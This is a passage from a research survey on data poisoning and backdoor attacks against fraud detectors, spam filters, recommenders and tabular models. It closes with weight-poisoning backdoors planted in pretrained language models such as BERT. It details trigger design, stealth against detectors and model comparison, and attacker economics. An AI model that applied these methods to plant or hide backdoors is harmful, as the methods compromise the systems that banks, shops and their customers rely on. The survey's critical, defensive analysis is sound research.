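| Active learning | 47–63 | 18–61 | 213–328 | 170–241 |

XGBoost with this defence stopped almost every theft by an attacker with limited knowledge. The active learning system benefited least, and in one case it did worse. With the defence, takings from the conservative black-box attack rose from €46,622 to €61,491. The results table correctly lists this as a 31.89% increase, but the paper's introduction gives the same figure as the smallest reduction in stolen money. The increase could be due to chance, because each setting was simulated only three times. The smallest actual reduction with limited knowledge was 13%, also for the active learning system.

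The defence works mainly by blocking the first theft from each victim. It was less effective at catching later thefts once the attacker had got through, and Paladini and colleagues say detecting these may need a different approach.

The defence also raised the number of false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. If a bank handles 100,000 legitimate transfers a week and wrongly flags 5% of them, the defence would add between about 670 and 4,100 false positives to the existing 5,000. Some of the improvement may come only from flagging more transfers. A fairer test would lower the ordinary detector's threshold until it produced as many false positives as the defence, then compare the amounts stolen. The paper instead compares the defence with outlier filters and a standard form of adversarial training, which adds deliberately distorted examples to the training data.

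The test also suited the defence unusually well, because the simulated attacker filled the fields it couldn't imitate with random values, and the defence trained the detector on transfers with random values in many of the same fields. A criminal who takes over the victim's banking session would have the right internet address and device, leaving the recipient as the main clue. Paladini and colleagues included such hijacked transfers among the ordinary synthetic frauds, but didn't design the defence specifically for them.

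### Complaints and chargebacks arrive late

Customers correct many false labels. For card payments, the correction often comes as a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the merchant. The bank can then change the stored label from "legitimate" to "fraudulent". If the dispute comes six weeks after the payment and the bank retrains every two weeks, it will already have trained about three models on the wrong label.

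Suppose a bank sees 1,000 frauds a week and its model stops 900. Of the other 100, customers report 80 after six weeks and never notice 20. If the bank trains on the past year's data, 480 frauds are mislabelled as legitimate because customers haven't reported them yet (6 × 80), and another 1,040 because customers never will (52 × 20). Together these make up 2.9% of the year's frauds. If the bank trains on only the past twelve weeks, the mislabelled share rises to 6%, and two-thirds of those are frauds that customers haven't reported yet.

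Leaving the latest six weeks out of training would remove the 480 late labels, but not the false labels on thefts that customers never notice. A fraudster who wants to poison the model therefore has good reason to target people who rarely check their accounts, or to keep each theft small. Small thefts earn less, but their false labels stay in the data longer.

The delay causes problems for the fraudster too. Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators may review a payment after the system has approved it and then block the card. The fraudster therefore can't tell from an approved payment whether the method is safe to repeat, and each card used to find out costs money.

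Correcting a false label in the stored data may not remove its effect on the model. If the bank trains every new model from scratch, the next one will use the corrected record. But if it only updates the old model on recent payments, the effect can remain until the bank trains on the correction.

False disputes, made by people who only want a free purchase, can label honest purchases as fraud. They could also unintentionally help missed frauds stay in the data as "legitimate". If a bank receives many false disputes, it may start to trust disputes less, and a cardholder who really was robbed may then have trouble getting the charge relabeled as fraud.

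A dishonest merchant could keep false labels in place more directly by refunding anyone who complains, since refunded customers have no reason to dispute the payment. The bank's records will show an ordinary purchase and refund unless the bank treats unexplained refunds as a warning sign.

### Money laundering leaves no one to complain

Banks also train models to detect money laundering, where the labels are even worse. The customer moving the money is often the person hiding its origin, so nobody has a reason to report a missed case. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a tool for generating laundering test data, notes that a bank's own reports to the authorities don't confirm that laundering took place. Even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely hears about it promptly, if at all.

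A launderer who gets past the model can therefore leave a "legitimate" label in the data for years. Innocent activity can also be labeled suspicious. *AMLgentex* describes investigators who flag a transaction out of caution after seeing many false alarms, and accounts that are suspected because they are connected to risky ones. In a hypothetical attack, someone could make an innocent business look suspicious by sending it money from a known criminal account.

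Recent work has only partly addressed the problem. Many new laundering detectors are graph neural networks, which learn from the network of payments between accounts. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) tests attacks that change the links in the payment network, but it holds the model's parameters fixed during the attack, so it measures evasion, not poisoning. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) proposes a defence against false labels in graph models generally and calls this kind of attack "underexplored". Neither paper tests whether a launderer could slowly change a bank's model by getting missed cases into its training data.

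### When the attacker can change the labels

An insider or someone who supplies labels doesn't have to evade the model, and can label a fraud as legitimate even if the victim complained the same day.

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of 1,000,000 insurance claims and trained a random forest. Its recall, the share of fraudulent claims it caught, fell from 88% to 47%.

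It isn't clear what the 5% refers to. One passage says 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels were flipped, and another says 5% of fraud labels. If 3% of the million claims were fraudulent, the first version would change 50,000 labels and the second only 1,500. The first would mark 48,500 honest claims as fraud, more than the 28,500 real frauds that kept that label. That could easily ruin a model, but it is hard to see how the second version, which relabels one fraud in twenty, would nearly halve recall.

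The results also contradict each other. Kure and colleagues report that after the attack, recall was 47%, the false positive rate was 2.8%, precision (the share of flagged claims that were really fraudulent) was 38% and accuracy was 74.5%. If the first three figures are right, about 3.5% of the claims were fraudulent and accuracy should be about 95%. For accuracy to be 74.5% with the same recall and false positive rate, about 45% of the claims would have to be fraudulent, and precision would then be around 93%.

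The order of the steps may also have distorted the results. According to the workflow description, the researchers poisoned the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If the test set also contained flipped labels, the evaluation would have counted the model as wrong when it correctly recognised honest claims that the researchers had relabelled as fraud. Zeng and colleagues cite the fall in recall as confirmation that random label changes can severely damage financial models. The danger is real in principle, but this experiment is poor evidence of how large it is.

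### Slow drift in mail and recommendations

Spam filters can drift in the same way if they train on their own classifications. Suppose a word appears in 100 of 5,000 spam messages and one of 5,000 legitimate ones. Under the SpamBayes formula, before smoothing, it scores 0.99. If 100 more spam messages with the word get past the filter and it learns them as legitimate, the score falls to 0.50, and the word no longer makes a message look like spam.

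But mail users can correct the mistake much sooner than bank customers usually do, because they see the spam in their inbox. If they report 90 of those 100 messages before the filter retrains, the score falls only to 0.94. A slow attack on a filter therefore has to use messages that people ignore rather than report, or accounts that the spammer controls.

A filter can also avoid learning from its own mistakes. SpamAssassin's automatic training relies on its other rules, so lowering a word's score doesn't by itself help the next message get a "legitimate" label. Banks could similarly use a separate check, such as a confirmation from the customer, to label a sample of payments. Malware on the customer's phone might defeat that check, but the thief would need to control the phone as well as get past the model.

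Recommenders are probably easier to shift slowly than spam filters. A false click doesn't take anyone's money or put junk in anyone's inbox, so nobody is likely to report it. If a shop trains on the last 90 days of clicks, an attacker can send ten false clicks a day instead of 900 at once. After 90 days, the training data contains the same 900 false clicks, but a detector that looks for sudden bursts is much less likely to catch them.

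Research on convincing fake activity supports part of this argument. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Chen and colleagues on a system that recommends cloud services. The attack generated realistic new interactions without altering existing ones. In one model, it raised by about 127% a measure of how often the chosen services reached the top 50. However, its budget of 10% allowed a lot of fake activity, and Zeng and colleagues don't describe the attacker spreading it over many rounds of retraining.

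The slow approach also costs the attacker more, because they must replace every account the shop closes during a three-month campaign. As soon as the campaign ends, the false clicks from its first weeks start to drop out of a 90-day training set.

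## Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoored model meets two conditions. It treats ordinary inputs as a clean model would, and it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains the trigger. If *T*(*x*) is the input *x* with the trigger added, and *y*<sub>t</sub> is the attacker's answer, then

$$f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\approx f_{\text{clean}}(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{backdoored}}(T(x))=y_t.$$

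*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, says that a stealthy backdoor should respond only to the intended trigger. If a spam filter let through every message containing an unusual word, users would soon complain, which could expose the backdoor.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor because ordinary test data rarely contains the trigger. If five messages in a test set of 20,000 contain it and the filter misjudges all five, its accuracy falls by 0.025 percentage points. An attacker would normally pick a rarer trigger.

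A rare trigger also makes the attack easier because, unlike the spammers who targeted Gmail, the attacker has no honest users to outvote. If nobody else uses the trigger word or combination of values, every training record that contains it has the attacker's label. The model can then learn the false rule without making more errors on other records.

### Triggers in email

A text trigger can be almost anything a model can recognise. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to filter poisoned samples out of a language model's training data, lists rare strings such as "cf", fixed sentences, unusual grammatical structures and writing styles. ToxScreen's test models include one that responds to "pls" and one that responds to Gen-Z slang. In another of its settings, the trigger is the name "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data, so an operator couldn't find it by searching that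 data.

A filter that scores each word separately is hard to backdoor with a single word. Suppose a spammer gets "cf" into 100 messages labelled legitimate, so that SpamBayes gives the word a score of about 0.005. If the spammer then adds "cf" to a message with ten words that each score 0.99, the message's score falls only from 1 to about 0.99, and it still goes to the spam folder. A neural network, however, can learn that "cf" overrides everything else in the message.

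The security company Kaspersky tried a backdoor on its own neural network, DeepQuarantine. According to *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, the network holds back suspicious mail so that analysts have time to write new rules before the system scans it again. It uses only technical headers: the order of the header fields, the name of the sender's mail program, and the Message-Id, a code that identifies each message. Kaspersky trains the network on headers from customers who agreed to share them, and labels them with the verdicts of its main anti-spam engine.

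The imagined attacker wants a rival company's mail quarantined. They copy the headers that the rival's mail program produces, add obvious phishing links to the body and send the messages to Kaspersky's customers. As in the focused attack on SpamBayes, the "spam" label is correct, and the attacker needs no access to Kaspersky's systems.

In the first experiment, the researchers put the rival's domain in the Message-Id and filled in the rest at random. They had to poison about 5% of the training data before the network leaned strongly towards quarantining the rival's real mail. In a training set of 100 million messages, that is five million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice. Some mail programs write the date into the Message-Id, so in the second experiment the researchers put the new model's release date there. This time, poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 messages, was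 enough to shift the network against the rival's mail on that day. Securelist reports these results as changes in the network's confidence, so they aren't directly comparable with the success rates in other studies.

Neither attack changed the network's precision or recall. Kaspersky draws its training and test data from the same stream of mail, so the researchers poisoned both at the same rate. Classifying the poisoned headers as spam therefore counted as correct in the test.

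More poison made the backdoor less precise. At 1% poison, the network relied mostly on the date and quarantined more mail from other companies whose codes also started with a date. The researchers could also detect both attacks by checking whether the old and new models' scores for legitimate mail differed more than the scores of two clean models normally do.

This comparison failed when they set the trigger date a year ahead, because none of the tests before release contained that date and the poisoned model looked normal. Such a backdoor might not still work when the day came. By then Kaspersky would have retrained the model many times, and the poisoned headers might have dropped out of the training data.

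The attacker doesn't have to add this trigger, because the rival's mail program writes the date into every message. The attacker therefore needs control over only the training data, whereas Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as also needing control over later inputs.

Some words defeat a filter without any poisoning and are easily mistaken for triggers. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes tests that added "magic words" or "magic sentences" to spam. When these were placed at the beginning of an email, filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, missed every spam message. This is evasion, because the words exploit what the filters learned from unpoisoned data. An operator can tell magic words from a trigger by testing them on a model trained without the suspect records, since only magic words will still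 work. Spammers who can evade a filter this easily also have less reason to plant a backdoor in it.

Defenders can also use triggers. *Paladin* (2025) proposes pairing triggers with tags in a language model's output to defend against phishing emails that such models write.

### Triggers in item titles

Some newer recommenders use a language model to predict which item from a list a person will choose next, based on the titles of items they chose before. Ning, Fan and Li (2025) attacked two of these systems, LLaRA and TALLRec, in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*. Their attack, BadRec, adds a trigger such as "5v" to the titles of several items. It then creates fake users with random or copied histories, each of whom chooses one of those items next. A model trained on these examples learns to recommend items with "5v" in the title, regardless of the user's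 taste.

The researchers tested short character strings, words and whole sentences as triggers, using data about music, films and games. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the recommender LLaRA recommended the item with the trigger in 95.7% to 100% of test cases. In the tests with character strings, LLaRA trained on clean data recommended the same item at most 7.4% of the time.

On ordinary lists, the poisoned model's first choice was right slightly more often than the clean model's in 17 of 18 tests, so an operator who compared the two on accuracy would usually have released the poisoned one. Most of these gains are probably noise. Judging from the reported percentages, the music and film tests seem to have used only about 120 and 95 cases, so one case moves the result by roughly a percentage point.

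The 1% poisoning rate applies only to LLaRA. TALLRec learns from very few examples, and the researchers trained it on 16 and poisoned one of them, or about 6%. The success rates for both systems also apply only if the item with the trigger is already among the candidates. A large shop first has to narrow millions of products to a shortlist, often with a different model, and a trigger that works only on the language model can't promote a product that isn't on that list.

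As a defence, Ning and colleagues built P-Scanner, a language model that reads every item's title and removes the item if any of the text seems out of place. They trained it on titles with artificial triggers. Some triggers were random, and others were written by a second language model that learned to produce the kinds P-Scanner got wrong. The table gives the range of results for character triggers across the three datasets.

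| Defence for LLaRA | Item with trigger recommended | First choice correct on ordinary lists |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 96–100% | 43–50% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 95–100% | 43–54% |
| Altering the user's history to see whether the recommendation changes | 46–85% | 41–53% |
| Rewriting every title | 2–10% | 27–34% |
| P-Scanner | 0–0.1% | 40–44% |

P-Scanner clearly did best, although it lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points on the music data. But the second language model may not be worth using. With triggers at random positions in the title, a version of P-Scanner trained without that model also stopped every attack, and it reduced accuracy less on two of the three datasets.

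A string like "5v" stands out in a song or film title. In an electronics shop, thousands of legitimate chargers have "5V" in their titles, so a scanner would have to either ignore the string or remove real products. Those titles would also make "5V" a worse trigger, because the training data would include many people who saw it and bought something else.

### A popular item as the trigger

A trigger can also be an item that real users have just bought or watched. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied recommenders that give each item a short code based on its content, then predict the code of the user's next item one piece at a time. The attacker can add a few false histories to the training data, look through the catalogue, and get the recommender's suggestions for any made-up history, but can't change titles or see inside the model.

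Each false history ends with a popular item, the trigger, followed by the target, an obscure item the attacker wants to promote. After retraining, the recommender should suggest the target to people who have just chosen the trigger. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal hose clamp. For a user who had just chosen the caliper, the clamp rose from outside the top 50 recommendations to first place.

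The researchers first filled the start of each false history with random items, and compared histories that contained the trigger with histories that didn't. They then tested AlignPoison itself, which uses the recommender's answers to choose one or two items to put before the trigger. AlignPoison gives priority to items that the recommender often suggests and that already tend to lead it to suggest the trigger next. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, in the share of top-ten lists that contained the target. All the test histories ended with the trigger.

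| Data | Poisoning rate | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

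Most of the effect comes from putting the trigger directly before the target. Choosing the earlier items carefully helped a lot at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but made almost no difference for office products at 1%. On the video data, doubling the poisoning rate didn't help either attack.

The amounts of poison were small. If the 0.5% rate applies to the 36,619 training records for industrial products, it amounts to about 184 false histories. The researchers paired targets with triggers from the 20 most popular items, so if they used all 20, each target got about nine false histories. But these datasets are far smaller than a real shop's.

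Limiting the number of queries to the recommender wouldn't stop the attack unless the limit was very strict. On the video data at 0.5%, an attacker limited to 100 queries still gained 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 without that limit.

Recommendation quality for users who hadn't just chosen a trigger item stayed stable on the Amazon data and fell slightly on the video data. Zhang and colleagues point out that their main measure doesn't establish that the target rises *only* after the trigger, so it is still unknown whether ToxScreen's extra condition is met.

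The AlignPoison researchers tested their attack against "Catch the Black Sheep", the 2015 detector that had also failed against IndirectAD. When set to flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as picking accounts at random would. A second detector, which looks for unusual patterns inside the model, was worse at distinguishing AlignPoison's histories from real ones than it was at distinguishing an older attack's. The paper doesn't study defences systematically.

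This backdoor is hard to find because the model is working normally. If many people really bought a clamp after a caliper, the recommender should suggest clamps to caliper buyers, and it learns the same rule from false purchase histories. The model's behaviour alone can't show whether the histories are real, so an operator has to examine the accounts that supplied them.

### Triggers in payment records

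In a table of payments or loan applications, the trigger is a set of values in certain fields. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who changes a few fields so that the model predicts they will repay. In the paper's attack, Tabdoor, the attacker has access to the training data but no knowledge of the model. The attacker sets one to three fields to fixed values in some records, and usually changes those records' labels too.

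The simplest triggers use values beyond the normal range. They work well, but an operator can find them by sorting the column. To make a less obvious trigger, an attacker sets three fields to their most common values, after checking that no real record has all three. This trigger needed a poisoning rate of up to 3% to succeed nearly every time on most models and datasets. A single out-of-range value often needed far less. In one test on forest data, 37 altered records, or 0.01% of the training set, were enough.

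Pleiter and colleagues also tested a version that leaves every label correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to records that already belong to the desired class. In the forest test, this took 121 records instead of 37. The attack worked more than 90% of the time in most experiments.

This version matters for payments because it doesn't require a false label. A fraudster could make many honest purchases with an unusual combination of amount, merchant and time, then use the same combination with a stolen card. But the honest purchases would otherwise look legitimate too, so the model probably wouldn't learn to weigh the combination above signs of fraud. The fraudster would also need to make a lot of them. Poisoning 1% of a dataset of 285,000 payments, nearly all legitimate, would take about 2,850 purchases.

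*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) makes the trigger harder to spot. The attacker turns categories such as occupation into numbers, based on how common each is, so that an optimisation method can adjust every field. The attacker then trains a model and searches for one small set of changes that pushes records towards the chosen class while keeping their values close to common ones. The attacker applies these changes to a random share of the training records, gives those records the chosen label, and turns the numbers back into categories.

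With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. It also worked on XGBoost when the attacker had designed the trigger on a different model. With 2% poisoned, it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on Google's AutoML service, which gave no warning.

One of the five datasets contains 284,807 real card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The reported success rates on this dataset are close to 100%, but they are much less informative about fraud than they seem.

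A fraudster wants the trigger to make a stolen payment look legitimate. With 1% of the data poisoned, CatBack reported success rates of 99.86% to 99.98% for this goal. If those rates counted only frauds, one failure would bring them below 99.84%, because the whole dataset contains fewer than 600 frauds. The rates therefore seem to include payments that were already legitimate, and by that measure a clean model that approved everything would score about 99.8%. The poison would also have taught the model little about fraud, because the attacker altered records at random and about 998 in every 1,000 were legitimate.

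The tests in the opposite direction are more convincing. When the trigger was meant to make payments look *fraudulent*, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time at the 1% poisoning rate, and a clean model would have flagged very few of those payments. The AutoML test and the tests of defences also used this goal. The motive for such an attack is less clear, since the attacker would have to get the trigger into somebody else's payment. The poisoning would also be obvious to anyone who counted the labels, because it raises the share of fraud in the training data from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

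CatBack could probably also get frauds approved, because it succeeded in both directions on census and bank-marketing data, where the two classes are closer in size. But on the card data it had no clear advantage over older methods. All 30 fields in that dataset are numerical, so its new treatment of categories went unused, and both Tabdoor and an attack adapted from image recognition did about as well. Most of the fields are also anonymised mathematical combinations of the original payment details, so there is no way to tell whether a thief could produce the trigger in a real purchase.

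### Defences for tabular data

Some defences performed differently against Tabdoor and CatBack. Spectral Signatures examines a trained model's internal activity to find records that the model processes unusually. It separated Tabdoor's poisoned records from clean ones in most tests, until the researchers changed the trigger to use values common in the target class. It failed against CatBack in more than 75% of cases.

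Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean data barely activates, then briefly retrains the model on clean data. In one Tabdoor test, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. CatBack tested it on two card-payment models. It reduced the success rate to 0.15% on one without lowering accuracy, but left it at 91% on the other. The first result contradicts the paper's abstract, which claims that Fine-Pruning and three other defences all fail.

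Neural Cleanse, a third defence, searches for an unusually small change that would push inputs into one class. It missed every CatBack backdoor, as did a fourth defence, Beatrix. Pleiter and colleagues had already noted that Neural Cleanse fails when there are only two classes, as there are in four of CatBack's five datasets.

Ordinary outlier detection did no better. On the census data, one common method found none of the 520 poisoned records. Another found 94, but it also flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean records.

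### Rare merchants in a purchase history

Banks also use models that process a customer's purchases in order. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) studies such models using sequences of merchant category codes, which identify the kind of business that took each payment. The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married. A fraud model could use the same kind of sequence, although none of these tasks is fraud detection.

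The attacker adds one or two rare codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reverses the labels of those sequences. After training, the same codes at the end of a sequence should reverse the model's answer. A customer could easily produce this trigger by buying from two unusual kinds of shop. With common codes, the attacker needed four or five in a row.

The results varied a lot between models and datasets, and in some runs the backdoor didn't work at all. The clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time on questions where guessing gives about 50%, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a good fraud model would respond.

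The researchers then tried to hide the backdoor from a bank that compares a new model's answers with the old one's. In one version, they started from the clean model and changed only the numbers that represent the two rare codes, so the answers for customers who never use those codes stayed exactly the same. On the marriage data, models altered this way gave the attacker's answer for 82% to 86% of sequences with the trigger. On the other two datasets, they did so for 41% to 76%.

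Another version contained a detector that passed any sequence in which it found the trigger to a separate, malicious part of the model. That part gave the answer the attacker wanted at least 95% of the time on average. But the whole model agreed with the clean one on only 71% to 89% of ordinary customers, so a bank that compared the two models' answers should have noticed the difference.

### Who could plant these backdoors

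Published success rates measure what happens once the poisoned data is in the training set, not whether a given attacker could put it there. The studies make very different assumptions about how much access the attacker has to the training data.

| Backdoor | What the attacker has to control | Who could plant it |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the Message-Id (DeepQuarantine) | A large volume of spam | An outside sender, probably with a botnet |
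| Popular item in a history (AlignPoison) | Fake accounts and access to recommendations | An outsider |
| Text in an item title (BadRec) | Several titles and many fake accounts | An insider, or possibly a large seller |
| Field values (Tabdoor, CatBack) | Stored records and usually their labels | An insider, a data supplier or an outside training firm |
| Rare merchant codes, by poisoning records | The histories and labels of 10% of customers | An insider or a data supplier |
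| Rare merchant codes, by changing the model | The model itself | An insider or a model supplier |

BadRec gives the example of an Amazon engineer who plants the trigger "5v" and sells it to retailers, who add it to their product titles. A seller could also try this alone, since marketplace sellers write their own titles and can buy fake accounts. In a shop with a million users, poisoning 1% of the data would take about 10,000 accounts, or $20,000 at $2 each. That is a lot to spend on promoting one product, but the trigger would work for everything the seller listed afterwards. The scheme's main weakness is that anyone can read the titles. If "Camera_5v" and "Kettle_5v" both rose quickly in the rankings, rivals would copy the trigger within days, and the shop would notice it too.

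Fraudsters outside the bank are in a much weaker position than the attacker in CatBack, who can see the whole training set and choose which records to change and how to label them. When Tajalli and colleagues designed the trigger on only 10% of the data, it still worked at least 99% of the time on card payments. But the attacker still chose the labels, which a fraudster outside the bank can't do. The poisoning was also on a smaller scale in Paladini and colleagues' simulation, where a thief with limited knowledge of the bank's system added at most 114 false labels. A poisoning rate of 1% would have taken almost 4,800.

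For payment models, the realistic attackers are therefore people with access to stored data or training, including suppliers of pretrained models. An insider may have simpler options, such as adding an account to a list of exceptions, but an auditor can read that list and find the account. The evidence of a backdoor is a few thousand ordinary-looking records among hundreds of thousands, and the insider may have left the bank before anyone uses the trigger.

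## When an attack built for one system works on another

An attack can transfer in three senses. Poisoned records designed on one model may also work on another. A single poisoned component, such as a language model that many companies download, may carry a backdoor into all of their systems. A scheme invented for spam filters may work on a shop's recommender or a bank's fraud model once the attacker has found the equivalent records to send. Researchers have run experiments on the first two. Whether a scheme carries over between mail, shops and banks depends mostly on how each operator gets its labels.

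### Why poison designed on a surrogate can work

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out when poison designed on a surrogate also works on the real target. Take one poisoned record and imagine changing its values slightly. Some changes raise the trained model's error faster than others, and the direction of fastest increase is the gradient. If the surrogate and the target have gradients in the same direction, poison designed on the surrogate also does the most damage to the target. For small changes, the share of the possible damage that the attacker achieves is roughly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

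$$\frac{\text{damage from the surrogate's poison}}{\text{damage from the best possible poison}}\approx\frac{\nabla\hat L\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla\hat L\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}=\cos\varphi .$$

Here *L* is the target's error on clean data after training on the poisoned record, and *L̂* is the surrogate's. The attacker does half of the possible damage if the angle φ is 60 degrees, and none if it is 90 degrees.

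An attack's success also depends on the size of the target's own gradient, which measures how much a single record can affect the target's error. If the gradient is small, even a perfect surrogate won't help much. Models with tighter limits on their complexity tend to have smaller gradients, which makes them harder to poison.

Demontis and colleagues tested whether poison designed on one model, the surrogate, also harms another, the target. They added up to 125 poisoned images to 500 clean images of handwritten 8s and 9s. Within each learning method, the poison did more damage to the more complex version. The best surrogate for poisoning was usually about as complex as the target, whereas evasion attacks transferred best from simple surrogates. Some poison did more damage when they designed it on a surrogate than on the target itself, because the search on the target had got stuck on a mediocre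 solution.

Random forests resisted the attacks fairly well, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model. The random forest also led to the smallest financial losses in Paladini and colleagues' bank simulation, although it wrongly flagged more customers. The two results involve very different attacks, so they only weakly support each other.

The attacker in the digit tests had big advantages. They knew which features the target used, could collect the same kind of data, and had a poisoning rate of 20%, which is far above what most outsiders could manage. Someone attacking a spam filter can collect plenty of mail, but few criminals have a bank's old payment records to train a surrogate on.

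### How quickly the results shrink

Published success rates often come from tests in which the attacker has seen the exact model. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested several attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). In one test, the victim took a network already trained on other images and trained its last layer on 2,500 new ones, 25 of them poisoned. The strongest attack, Bullseye Polytope, made the classifier mislabel a chosen image 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's network. On two networks the attacker hadn't seen, it succeeded 8.5% of the time, and no other attack reached 10%.

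Ordinary training choices also weakened the attacks. Feature Collision, an older attack, succeeded 92% of the time in a recreation of its original test. The rate fell to 51% when the victim trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, which is standard practice, and to 7% when Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image.

They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%, and found no consistent pattern in the success rates. An attack that works by poisoning 1% of the data in a small experiment may therefore do better or worse when it poisons 1% of a company's data.

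The poisoned pictures in these image attacks were supposed to look natural and carry the right label, so the attacker could alter each pixel only slightly, and the effect of such small changes depends on the details of one network. An attacker who sends a spam filter 90,000 words doesn't face this limit. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed no surrogate model and should work to some degree on any filter that counts words. Crude poison probably transfers better for this reason, but it is also easier to find.

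### One attack for several recommenders

A study of recommenders by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, gives some support to this idea. They trained an attack called PC-Attack on public data from the review site Yelp, then used it on a film site and two groups of Amazon products. The attack doesn't assume that the two sites share any users or items. It learns general patterns in how users interact with items, such as how popular items connect to the rest of the catalogue.

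The attacker then collects a small part of the target's data, starting from a popular item and following links to its buyers and the other items they bought. PC-Attack estimates how users and items would be related if the promotion had succeeded. It looks for users who would then be interested in the target item, and fills the fake profiles with items those users have in common, plus some popular ones as camouflage.

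Zeng and colleagues tested seven recommender models on three datasets. They added 50 fake profiles to each dataset and measured what share of real users had the target item in their top 50 recommendations. The results varied widely, even for a single model. Against a neural recommender called NCF, PC-Attack got the target into the top 50 for 95% of users on the film site, 65% of car-parts shoppers and 20% of tool shoppers. Profiles with random ratings did so for 88% of the tool shoppers.

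PC-Attack beat the random profiles in 13 of the 21 tests and lost in the other 8. The random profiles need almost no knowledge of the target, so this is a modest advantage for a much more complicated method. But PC-Attack's fake profiles were harder to detect. On the film data, a 2015 detector found about 3% of them, compared with 25% of the random ones.

The reported reach is hard to interpret because the results table has no figures from before the attack. The film site has only 721 films, so a random list of 50 would include any given film 7% of the time. The number of fake accounts, 50, is equal to 6.4% of its real user count. The table also gives identical results, to four decimal places, for two of the older attacks in every test, so one of those columns was probably copied by mistake.

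PC-Attack could use up to 10% of the target system's data. That is under 3,000 interactions on the film site, but two million on a shop with a million users who have each bought 20 things. On the film data, the attack worked nearly as well with a smaller share. The attacker also needs to know who has already bought the target item, and an operator could make this harder to find out by hiding customers' histories.

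### A backdoor inside a downloaded model

Many text classifiers start from a pre-trained language model. A company downloads one and fine-tunes it, training it a little further on its own labelled examples. If the downloaded model contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, one attacker can reach every company that uses the model without sending any of them a record.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested this on BERT, a language model from Google. The attacker's main problem is that fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. Suppose *L*<sub>P</sub> is low when inputs with the trigger get the attacker's chosen answer, and *L*<sub>FT</sub> is the loss that the company will minimise. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step of fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore trains the model to minimise

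$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big),$$

where the second term penalises models in which the two goals conflict. An attacker who doesn't have the company's data uses a similar public dataset to estimate *L*<sub>FT</sub>.

Before the poisoned training, Kurita and colleagues also replaced BERT's embedding of each trigger word, the list of numbers that represents it, with the average embedding of ten words typical of the desired class. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mn". They almost never appear in the company's examples, so fine-tuning hardly alters their embeddings.

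The backdoor worked every time when the company fine-tuned BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Spam filtering was harder to attack, as the table shows for a filter fine-tuned on mail from the Enron collection. The F1 score combines precision and recall, averaged over spam and legitimate mail, and 100 is perfect.

| Attack on the downloaded model | Spam with trigger let through | F1 score on ordinary mail |
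|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| Simple poisoning, using the company's own training mail | 97.1% | 41.0 |
| Full method, using the company's own training mail | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Full method, using a different mail collection | 60.5% | 68.8 |

The 97.1% is misleading because simple poisoning probably just ruined the filter. If about 70% of the mail is legitimate, a filter that lets everything through scores about 41. A company would also reject a filter that scored 68.8. The only usable backdoor is therefore the 57.8% version, and its attacker needed the company's own training mail. Kurita and colleagues also put 30 trigger words into each spam message, when the average message had only 328 words. They suggest that spam was difficult to attack because the Enron spam contains obvious signs, such as repeated mentions of drugs.

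A company can weaken the backdoor without knowing it is there. When Kurita and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches of training examples, the backdoor's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 63%. They couldn't test the higher learning rate on spam because training became unstable.

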